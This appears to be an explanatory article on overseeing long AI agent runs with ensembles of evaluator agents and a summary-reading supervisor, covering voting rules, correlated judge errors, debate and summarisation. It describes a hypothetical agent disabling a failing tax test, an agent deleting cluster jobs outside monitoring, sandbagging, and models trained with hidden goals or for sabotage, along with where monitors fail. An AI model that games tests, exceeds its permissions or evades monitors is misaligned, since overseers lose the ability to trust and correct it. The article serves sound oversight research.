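# Overseeing long AI tasks with many evaluator agents and a supervisor who reads their summaries

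## What the arrangement is and why long tasks call for it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems well when their work is too long or too difficult for the overseer to judge without help. The problem has become common because of AI agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and take many steps towards a goal without waiting for instructions after each one. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute report that tests of recent agents produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They add that reviewers' time cannot grow at the same rate.

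One way to oversee a long AI task is to have other AI agents do most of the reading. Several evaluators examine the work, and either they or other models summarize the findings. A supervisor, who can be a person or a model, reads the summaries and decides what to accept, check or stop.

### Too difficult, or too long

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and researchers have since used it for two different problems. The first is that the overseer may lack the ability to judge the work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in this sense, defining it as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach broadly human-level performance. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) likewise treats it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. A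 manager with no training in cryptography who must approve a new encryption scheme has this problem, and another month of reading may not help much.

In other cases the overseer could judge any piece of the work but has no time to judge all of it. A programmer can understand any one of the ten thousand edits an agent made overnight, but can't get through all of them in a morning.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that the shortage of time is the more central case. A developer has to oversee a great many actions, so it must set a budget for each, such as a number of minutes of human labour. That budget determines how subtle a problem the overseer can catch, and it will be far below the budget of the whole AI project. Shlegeris also expects much of the risk from AI to come from early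 transformative models that are not far above human ability. It seems implausible that such a model could take a dangerous action that would stay hidden even if the developer spent the entire project's budget examining it, but it is easy to imagine an action too subtle for the ordinary budget. On this view, a technique for scalable oversight is worth having if it gives better judgment for the same human time, or the same judgment in less time. Shlegeris concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, because no budget would be enough.

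In an example from the discussion beneath the post, an agent is told to fix a bug, writes code, runs tests and submits the change. The reviewer has to judge how good the change is and whether it opens a security hole, but does not have to know what the best possible change would have been. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) similarly treats review as a limited resource to use where it improves quality most, because a code reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable module has less capacity for a fragile one.

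The argument fits long agent runs well, though not perfectly. A competent person could assess most of the steps, such as file edits and searches, but Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers must also connect events at distant points in a transcript. An edit that looks fine at step 200 may be wrong because of something the agent learned at step 9,000. Length therefore adds some difficulty that checking each step separately does not remove. The arrangement also helps far more with a shortage of time than with a shortage of ability, because if no evaluator can tell a sound encryption scheme from a broken one, adding more evaluators will not make their reports informative.

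### A run of 16 million tokens

Suppose an agent spends several days moving a company's billing software into a new programming language, and the run comes to 16 million tokens. That size is realistic, since the AI research run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed generated almost 13 million. A year earlier, the same institute had capped attempts in one set of tests at 2.5 million, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025).

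A token averages about three quarters of a word in English prose, so the billing run is equivalent to about 12 million words. Bowman and colleagues put the reading time of a 5,000-word story at 15 to 30 minutes. At that pace, one person would need 600 to 1,200 hours, or 15 to 30 working weeks, to read the run. It would probably take longer in practice, because program code and error messages are slower to read than stories.

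Models, too, can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, counted in tokens, is called the context window. The GPT-3 models of 2021 had windows of 2,048 tokens. By April 2025, Simon Willison's weblog listed three OpenAI models that accept a million tokens, but even a window that size holds only a sixteenth of the billing run.

Oversight of the run begins with its transcript, which records all of the messages and tool calls from the task agent (the agent whose work is under review) and the results it received. A program cuts the transcript into 800 segments of 20,000 tokens, each short enough for one evaluator to read in full. A segment of that length leaves plenty of room in a modern context window for the task agent's original assignment, the rules it had to follow and the questions the evaluator must answer.

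Suppose that in segment 412 the task agent disables a failing test of how the software rounds sales tax, then continues working. The evaluator for that segment reports what happened and where. Evaluators also report on the other 799 segments, and most of those reports are routine. At 200 tokens each, the reports total 160,000 tokens, still the length of a long novel, so a summarising model condenses them in batches, then condenses the results until a few pages remain. A summary is any condensed report that goes upward in place of the material it describes, whether in free text or fixed fields.

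If the line about the disabled test reaches the supervisor, the supervisor can drill down by following the claim back to the passage in segment 412 that supports it. The supervisor can also escalate the case by sending it to a more capable model or a human specialist for closer inspection. Evaluators can escalate too, by passing an urgent case straight to the supervisor. In the end the supervisor accepts the work, sends it back or stops it.

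The evaluators whose findings go into one summary form an ensemble, and more than one may read the same segment. Extra evaluators help most when they make mistakes on different cases. If every evaluator treats a disabled test as routine, adding a fifth to the first four helps little. Mistakes that tend to occur on the same cases are called correlated errors.

Supervisor load is the amount the supervisor must read and decide for one task, in this case a few pages and a handful of decisions. Total oversight cost is that load plus all the computation that evaluators and summarisers use. A developer can buy computation more easily than expert attention. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) gives a price of $10 per million input tokens for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. At that price, one pass over the billing run costs $160, not counting the evaluators' instructions and output.

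### Who supervises, and what the verdict is for

A human supervisor may know what the company wanted, but reads slowly and gets tired. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but impactful errors when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers who work with coding agents judge what the agent did by its plan and whether the code is correct by whether it passes tests, and they skim the rest. A developer with those habits could easily miss a disabled tax test.

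A supervising model can keep pace with the agent, so it can step in mid-run. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025), whose main concern is efficiency, the supervisor receives the overall task, a summary of the interaction and the agent's recent actions. It can then approve what the agent is doing, add a hint, or correct the information the agent is working from. The supervisor need not be a large model. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compared five models as live supervisors over 87 agent runs, and the two that prevented the most damage, after subtracting a penalty for interruptions, were Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Someone still has to make sure the supervising model can be trusted, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists this regress of trust as an unresolved problem.

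How a verdict is used matters as much as who gives it. A developer training an agent turns each verdict into a reward, so it needs many verdicts, and the agent can learn to exploit any mistake the evaluators make consistently. Shlegeris distinguishes two ways oversight can fall short during training. Throughput is too low when the budget doesn't buy enough verdicts, and latency is too high when verdicts arrive late, which makes training on the agent's recent output less effective.

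There is usually more time for review before a release, and AI reviewers are already in use. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it had tested too many models and benchmarks to review every transcript manually, so it used language models to look for cheating. Anthropic's open-source testing tool Petri runs auditor agents in parallel, then uses model judges to score each conversation and pick out the most worrying ones for people to read. For its own audit of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had two investigator models each pursue about 1,300 starting instructions, for about 2,600 investigations in all. These auditors question a model, whereas the evaluators in the billing example read a record of its work, but they still give an idea of what combining many agents' findings can add. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), also from Anthropic,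 reports that in 13% of attempts, a single investigator agent uncovered a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the figure to 42%.

Once an agent is acting in the world, evaluators have to judge its actions before they cause harm. If the billing agent can send invoices, rejecting its code a week later will not recall the ones already sent. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026) observes that long, unattended runs rule out reviewing every action before it executes. Evaluators can read each segment as soon as the agent finishes it, but some actions must be checked sooner. For agents under test, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that designers specify in advance when activity must stop without waiting for supervisors to agree.

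### Where the design comes from

The design combines parts from several lines of research, and no published work seems to propose the complete design under a name of its own. LessWrong's index page *Scalable Oversight* lists debate, iterated distillation and amplification, and imitative generalization as variants, none of which matches this design.

The arrangement rests on the idea that people or models can solve a hard problem in small pieces, with each worker seeing only one piece. The research organisation Ought studied this idea as "factored cognition", and two 2018 proposals applied it to training. In iterated amplification, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, a hard question is split into simpler ones, and the answers to those are put together to train the model. In recursive reward modelling, people supervise a model with help from an assistant model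 that raises points relevant to the judgment, and they supervise the assistant in the same way.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built a working version for books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although its context window held only a few pages. A program cut the book into chunks and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries in order, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. Each pass was meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. To help it follow the story, the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level. People judged each summary only against the text it was made from, so they could supervise a step without having read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same data from people who read entire books would have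 cost over fifty times as much per data point.

The results were mixed. On 40 popular books from 2020, just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and the models did significantly worse than human writers on average. Whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the separate steps because errors accumulated as summaries were combined. Splitting the books into passages also caused errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss themes built from many small hints, because each hint is too minor to include in a chapter summary. However, a reader could trace an isolated fact in the top summary down the tree to the original text, which is effectively drill-down. The researchers called it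 an open question how far natural tasks can be split this way.

Anthropic later applied the method to monitoring. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarises each interaction with Claude, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. A model then combines many of these summaries, usually for one user, into a report that cites representative interactions. When a report suggests abuse, reviewers read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This is the working system most similar to the arrangement, but it looks for misuse by customers across many interactions, whereas the billing company wants to find faults in a single long run.

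The nearest general statement of the idea is Foster's more recent *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), which describes overseeing continuously running agents as allocating scarce attention, with summaries, rules for escalation, and automated supervisors where there isn't enough human attention. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that people already propose hierarchies of agents supervising agents, with a human somewhere at the top.

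### Debate, and the single monitor

Debate is the best-known alternative. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the judge as assessing the arguments rather than the underlying task. Debate offers protection because each side gains by exposing the other's errors. Evaluators divide the reading among themselves and have no opponents, and the supervisor may get only one account of what they found.

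That could be a weakness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews experiments on consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for an answer and a judge asks questions. When experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than under debate. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An ensemble's summary is a milder case because nobody has told the evaluators to defend a wrong answer, but here too nobody argues the other side. Debate, however, needs a question to argue about, and finding one in 16 million tokens is much of the work. The two methods could be combined, with evaluators finding the disabled tax test and two models then debating whether it mattered.

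The simpler alternative is one monitor that reads everything. This works well for a transcript that fits in the monitor's context window, because nothing is lost in summaries. But no other evaluator can catch what the monitor misses, and *Safe AI Evaluation* warns that a single supervisor may overlook consequences outside its expertise. On the billing run, a monitor with a million-token window would have to read in at least sixteen stretches and carry notes from each to the next, so it would be summarizing its own findings. It could still connect related events within each stretch. If the task agent switched the tax test back on in segment 430, a monitor reading that segment together with segment 412 could see that the problem had been fixed. With separate evaluators, the one who read only segment 412 would report a fault, the one who read only segment 430 would see a test coming back on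 for no obvious reason, and someone further up would have to connect the two.

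## How several evaluators divide the work and combine their verdicts

In the billing example, each evaluator read one segment, so the evaluators of segments 412 and 430 each saw only half of what happened to the tax test. A developer can divide the work in other ways and must also choose a rule for turning several verdicts into one.

### Ways to divide the work

Dividing by segment requires the least reading, because evaluators read each token only once, but it provides no second opinions. If the evaluator of segment 412 has a 70% chance of noticing a disabled test, the whole ensemble of 800 has a 70% chance too, since the other 799 never see the passage. Overlapping segments would help a little. If a new 20,000-token segment started every 10,000 tokens, nearly every passage would have two readers, but the evaluators would read twice as many tokens in total. Segments 412 and 430 are about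 360,000 tokens apart, though, so no reasonable overlap would let one evaluator see the relevant passages in both.

Evaluators can also each take a different question. One could look only for security holes while another checks whether the agent's claims about its own work match the record. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores cybersecurity agents on five criteria worth 20 points each: how well the agent combined information, how sound its reasoning was, how it used its tools, whether it took a sensible path, and how it recovered from errors. Every judge scores all five. Giving each criterion to a specialist would take fewer judgments but leave only one opinion on each criterion.

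Evaluators can differ in authority as well as in subject. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) studied an agent that explores software repositories. They added a panel of judges and a coach in 24 of their 408 runs. At each turn, the panel reads the run so far and writes a diagnostic report for the coach, but never addresses the agent directly. The coach also sees the agent's current action, and either lets it pass, adds a hint, or rejects the agent's attempt to finish.

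Another way to divide the work is to have some evaluators argue about a run and another decide. *No One Monitor Fits All* compares five monitoring strategies across five models and two types of task. Averaged over the models, the best strategy was blind debate, in which the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the run. On tasks where the agent might cheat to earn its reward, the agent's reasoning could mislead judges who read it. The gain depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o improved by 0.31 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while GPT-5 needed only to read the run directly. A developer would have to test this division of work with the model it intends to use.

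A third option is to give evaluators different methods. For the billing software, one evaluator could read the transcript while another feeds old invoices to the finished program and compares the totals. Anthropic built three auditing agents that use different methods. The investigator chats with a model, searches its training data and examines its internal workings. The evaluation agent writes and runs tests for one named behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted, but a person still had to review many suspicious transcripts.

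In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much an investigator agent's success depends on its tools. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and deny them, then tested the agent with 13 sets of tools, running it 16 times per set on each model. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour about 37% of the time. With the two best sets, in which a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts, it succeeded more than 50% of the time. Some behaviours needed a particular tool. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent never found the behaviour through chat, but found it 88% of the time with a tool for interpreting the model's internal activity.

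But tools that revealed good evidence when the researchers ran them alone often helped the agent little. It would try a useful tool five or ten times and go back to chatting, follow a false lead, or see the hidden behaviour and mistake it for an accident. Making each evaluator responsible for a single tool and requiring it to use that tool thoroughly might help.

The last option is repetition, where several evaluators do the same job with the same tools. This helps when success depends on where an evaluator happens to look first. In *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026), agents explored simulated worlds to find anomalies. A small agent working alone succeeded on 15.7% of tasks, at $0.03 per task. Adding a frontier model to review its run raised the success rate to 35.8%, and six small explorers with a reviewer reached 55.9%, at $0.69 per task. A frontier agent exploring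 alone had a similar success rate, 54.9%, but cost almost five times as much, at $3.22 per task.

Six small explorers without special training reached a success rate of only 36.2%, so using several explorers did not make up for their lack of skill. Success also did not improve when the frontier model reviewed the frontier agent's own run (53.5%). Review seems to help most when the reviewer is stronger than the explorer.

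### Majority votes and single objections

Suppose five evaluators read the same segment, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose the three. The chances for exactly four and all five are 36.0% and 16.8%. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single evaluator.

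This is the reasoning behind the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which shows that a majority's accuracy approaches certainty as more independent voters join, provided each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single voter. For example, five evaluators who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 32% of the time. This can easily happen in oversight. Most segments of the billing run contain no fault, so an evaluator can judge nearly all segments correctly and still miss most of the disabled tests.

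A more sensitive rule is to flag a segment if any evaluator objects. If each evaluator has a probability p of catching a fault, the chance that at least one of n catches it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 40% and five evaluators, that is 92%. The same formula applies to false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly flags 5% of sound segments, five together wrongly flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The next table applies these numbers to the billing run. Each evaluator catches a given fault 40% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of sound segments, and all mistakes are independent.

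| Rule for flagging a segment | Chance of catching a fault | False alarms in 800 sound segments |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, who objects | 40% | 40 |
| Any one of five objects | 92% | 181 |
| At least two of five object | 66% | 18 |
| At least three of five object | 32% | 1 |

Requiring two objections catches more faults and raises fewer false alarms than relying on a single evaluator, but it takes five times as much reading. Which rule is best depends on what happens to a flagged segment. If three of the 800 segments contained faults, the any-one rule would probably find two or all three of them, but it would also raise about 180 false alarms. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends the segment to another model for a closer look, but the rule would be a poor choice if a flag woke an engineer at night or stopped the run.

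Some published success rates use the lenient rule. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent may submit up to ten guesses about a model's hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. A supervisor who receives those guesses still has to work out which one to believe.

### Anthropic's aggregating agent

Combining reports can help even when a majority vote would be useless, as Anthropic's investigator agent shows. Its test comes from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams who did not know the goal to find it. One agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and combining many investigations raised the figure to 42%.

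Anthropic says the single investigator tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running it repeatedly can help, because a fresh run may start from a different idea. An outer agent combined the findings from the separate runs. According to Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the outer agent started with ten randomly chosen reports, and each investigation took three to eight hours.

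If each report has a 13% chance of containing the answer, at least one of ten will contain it about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). This assumes the reports are independent, which is fair because every run examined the same model from the same starting point. The outer agent's 42% is well below 75%, so it probably often received a report with the right answer and chose a different one. This is a rough estimate. The outer agent may also have pieced the goal together from several incomplete reports, which would mean it overlooked even more of the complete ones.

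A majority vote would have done far worse than the outer agent. On average, only 1.3 of the ten reports would name the hidden goal, and a majority of six or more would almost never do so. The outer agent had to pick out a correct minority report based on its evidence.

Anthropic cautions that its results may not carry over to other models, because it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them. It also notes that researchers planted the goal deliberately, while faults that arise on their own may look different, and that the agents struggled to keep track of long investigations in ways that people would not.

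A person can combine the verdicts instead. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

### When evaluators make the same mistakes

The small explorers in the 3D worlds fell even further short of the formula. One reviewed explorer succeeded 35.8% of the time. If six were independent, at least one should succeed 93% of the time, but the actual rate with six was 55.9%. The reviewer may account for some of the gap. But the tasks also differed, and an anomaly that is hard for one explorer to find is probably hard for the other five.

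Such correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding evaluators. Suppose n evaluators each score a segment, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have correlation r. If the errors were independent, averaging the scores would divide the variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, by n. Correlation makes the variance of the average larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the panel is equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent evaluators. With r = 0.5, nine evaluators are equivalent to 9 / 5, or 1.8, independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, so at that correlation even a thousand evaluators are equivalent to fewer than two.

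Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The first five provided 90% of that.

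The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes, the majority was right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best judge requires items with known answers, which a developer may not have.

The nine judges were also wrong about one time in eleven when they all agreed, although independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Ambiguous items explain only part of the problem, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli notes that correlations may differ in open-ended work such as code review, which is closer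 to what the billing evaluators do.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

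The cause of the correlation is uncertain. The correlation hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each item. Faulty answer keys could explain some of it, because accurate judges will tend to agree with each other against a wrong label.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same trend. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, they report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Two accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated, so a measure of similarity has to account for the agreement expected by chance. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement. If two models with the same accuracy are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the excess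 is 9 points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure refines this calculation by also considering which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

Researchers had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did ten points better on a multiple-choice version of the test. An evaluator may thus share a blind spot with the task agent as well as with other evaluators. Whether evaluators might deliberately side with the task agent is a separate problem.

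A diverse ensemble usually beats copies of one monitor, but using models from different companies does not guarantee diversity. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check e-commerce labels. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Kohli found hardly any advantage from mixing families, and the three most correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different companies.

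In tests by Hossain and colleagues, mixing strong and weak models made the judges' errors more independent. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But independence only helps if the extra judges are accurate enough. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. On a safety dataset, where the frontier judges had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.0%.

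The effective number therefore measures how much independent information a panel has, not how accurate its verdicts will be. The average correlation between judges can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues show that if a few judges share a particular weakness, the average may fall while the majority verdict becomes less reliable.

### Weighting the judges

It seems sensible to give better evaluators more weight. Guo and colleagues weight each judge by how well the same model does when it attempts the task itself. They rank the judges by their average score on the task. With N judges, the judge ranked R gets N − R + 1 points, and its weight is its share of all the points. With eight judges and no ties, the best solver gets 8 of 36 points, or 22%, and the worst gets 3%. The weights change from task to task, so a model that is good at cryptography but poor at web security has more influence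 on cryptography tasks.

This works for exercises with checkable answers. A company could not realistically have every evaluator migrate its billing software first, so it would have to base the weights on small test tasks, and those weights might not suit the full migration. Evaluators that do a task well also don't always judge it well.

Guo and colleagues use a two-stage vote to decide why a run failed. The judges first pick the most common broad category of failure, then the most common subtype within it. Voting on the category first can change the result. Suppose five of eight judges blame poor exploration but split two, one, one and one over its subtypes, while the other three all blame the same wrong hypothesis. The two-stage vote picks poor exploration, which most of the judges blamed, whereas a single vote on subtypes would pick the wrong hypothesis.

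Weighting judges' votes does little to correct errors the judges share. Kohli weighted each judge by its measured accuracy, and the panel's score on the main dataset rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that also accounted for correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

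Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting method. One of their options ranks a verdict lower when the judges who support it tend to make the same mistakes. Their method chose a plain majority vote on all eight outside datasets they tested for factual accuracy. A developer may get more from using trusted examples to find its best evaluators, or the faults that every evaluator misses, than from using them to choose a voting method.

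### Faults that no single transcript reveals

Some faults stay hidden no matter how many evaluators read the transcript. Suppose the new billing software prints a delivery address on an invoice. The address looks normal but may come from another customer's record, and an evaluator who sees only this output may have no way to tell. An evaluator who can run the program can change the other customer's data, run it again and see whether the address on the invoice changes.

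Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied faults of this kind, which consist of a difference between two runs. Xu includes sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and behaving differently under observation. Both depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

Xu gives a limit on how well any monitor can do with one transcript. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty transcripts that the monitor blocks and the share of clean ones that it approves. Guessing gives 50%. Let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves, and let P₀(A) and P₁(A) be the probabilities that a clean run and a faulty run, respectively, produce a transcript in A. Balanced accuracy then equals ½ + ½(P₀(A) − P₁(A)).

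The difference in the brackets cannot exceed the total variation distance between clean and faulty runs, which is the largest gap between their probabilities for any set of transcripts. If that distance is 0.4, no monitor can score above 70%. If clean and faulty runs produce each transcript equally often, the distance is zero and every monitor scores 50%. An ensemble has the same limit when all its members read the same transcript, because their combined verdict depends only on that transcript.

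In Xu's main experiment, models acted as privacy monitors for 40 types of personal data. The average scores show that a monitor needs both a second run and instructions for comparing it with the first:

| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% |
| One transcript, with instructions to imagine a second run and compare | 50.4% |
| Two actual runs, without a comparison rule | 65.8% |
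| Two actual runs and a comparison rule | 90.0% |

The imagined runs were useless because the models usually repeated the value they had already seen. Monitors also missed plainly visible faults. When the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address, nine models averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Telling seven of the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. This supports giving an evaluator a specific question rather than asking whether a segment looks safe.

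Xu then tested seven models on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Given a single transcript, the models performed at chance at every length. Given two runs and the comparison rule, five models held steady or improved as sessions grew. The other two, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points and were barely better than chance on the longest sessions, a drop that could not be predicted from their nearly perfect scores on short ones.

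The models in these experiments, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are much less capable than the best current models, and newer ones may do better. A developer should still test each evaluator on transcripts as long as those it will have to read, because 64 turns is very short compared with the billing run. The limit on single transcripts applies to any model, so the developer needs a second run for this class of fault. Xu's method also assumes that the overseer can repeat the run with one thing changed, and that the system does not detect the test and change its behavior.

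Xu's work also shows that evaluators can agree and be wrong. Two frontier models approved all 40 cases in an early version of the test, judging that a single transcript could not reveal the leak. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the problem. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

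### Whether evaluators should confer

Evaluators could discuss their findings before reaching a verdict. This might help the evaluators of segments 412 and 430 connect what they saw, but it could also make evaluators more likely to share the same errors.

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when models confer. Six models from different companies rated their agreement with 90 moral statements on a seven-point scale. They answered alone, in a shared chat lasting four rounds, or through a supervisor who spoke with each model in turn, passed on summaries of the others' answers and tried to bring them to a single answer. Most groups converged, sometimes on more extreme ratings than their members gave alone.

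The researchers had another model classify the reasons agents gave for converging. In the shared chats, Claude 3.5 Haiku cited peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in only 0.2%. A group's tendency to conform may therefore depend heavily on which models are in it. Agents cited peer pressure less often when they heard from each other only through the supervisor, but the rate rose from 28.5% to 43.9% when the researchers told the supervisor to push agents away from their first answers. Hardly any agents cited a wish to please the supervisor, so the extra pressure seems to have come from what they heard about the other agents.

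These results show conformity but not necessarily error, since the moral statements had no answer key. Erisken and colleagues also chose a prompt that led most groups to agree. Later models may behave differently.

In *POIROT* (2026), which used tasks with correct answers, agents in a team voted on which part of the team had caused a failure, and at one stage many of their votes became unanimous. After the agents were questioned, unanimity fell in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, from between 30% and 79% of cases to between 1% and 41%. But the agents did not return to their earlier judgments. On a benchmark built around a team of trading agents, questioning partly restored the results for two models, but they remained 17 to 35 points below the earlier stage. On another benchmark, it made the results worse for all three models because agents ended up blaming parts that were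 not at fault. Once evaluators have influenced one another, it may be hard to recover what each would have concluded alone.

It seems better to let evaluators finish separately and compare results afterwards. In *DeepFact* (2026), agents first checked factual claims on their own. One agent then audited another by examining both sets of results and deciding between them. In every pairing, the result after the audit was more accurate than the audited agent's own, and weaker agents could improve on the work of stronger ones.

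For the billing run, the developer would keep the original reports from the evaluators of segments 412 and 430. Another evaluator could then read the two together, notice that the same test had been turned off and later turned back on, and check the relevant passages. This works only if both reports mention the test. *DeepFact* found that the stronger and weaker agents audited about equally well, which suggests that the audits were limited by the evidence the first agents had gathered.

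## How evaluators' findings are condensed into summaries

Anyone reading the reports on segments 412 and 430 can connect them only if they also make clear that they concern the same test, and if every round of summarising keeps that detail. The developer therefore has to decide what evaluators must report and in what form.

### What a summary has to contain

A supervisor can act on a specific finding, such as "the agent disabled a failing test of sales-tax rounding", much more easily than on a vague one, such as "there were some problems with testing". The supervisor also needs to know how serious the finding is, what evidence supports it and where in the transcript to look. Without a location, anyone investigating further has to search 16 million tokens for the passage again.

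Evaluators should report severity and confidence separately. An evaluator may be only 30% sure that the agent exposed customer data but certain that it misspelled a heading. On a single scale of "concern", both could score 3 out of 10.

Summaries usually merge several opinions into one, so they easily lose dissent. Suppose five evaluators rate the severity of the disabled test from 0 to 10. If three give it 8 and two give it 1, the average is 5.2. If all five give it 5, the average is 5. A supervisor who sees only the averages would treat the two cases alike, even though the evaluators in the first case disagree about whether there is a problem.

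The tool that Pilditch and colleagues built preserves dissent by storing each judge's vote in its own row, along with the turn it concerns, the judge's model and a repetition number. A user can regenerate a report from the stored results without calling the judges again, but the developer has to keep the original transcripts because the tool takes excerpts from them.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, describes an incident in which there was no transcript to consult. An agent working outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of jobs from a computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

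### One finding in four forms

Suppose three evaluators read segment 412, in which the agent disables the test at step 31. Two of them consider this serious. The third expects the agent to restore the test, because the agent adds that task to its to-do list at step 35. The supervisor could receive this invented finding in any of four forms:

| Form | What the supervisor reads |
|---|---|
| Bare score | Segment 412: 6.3 out of 10. |
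| Free text | The agent made good progress on the tax module. It had trouble with one of the rounding tests and set it aside for now. |
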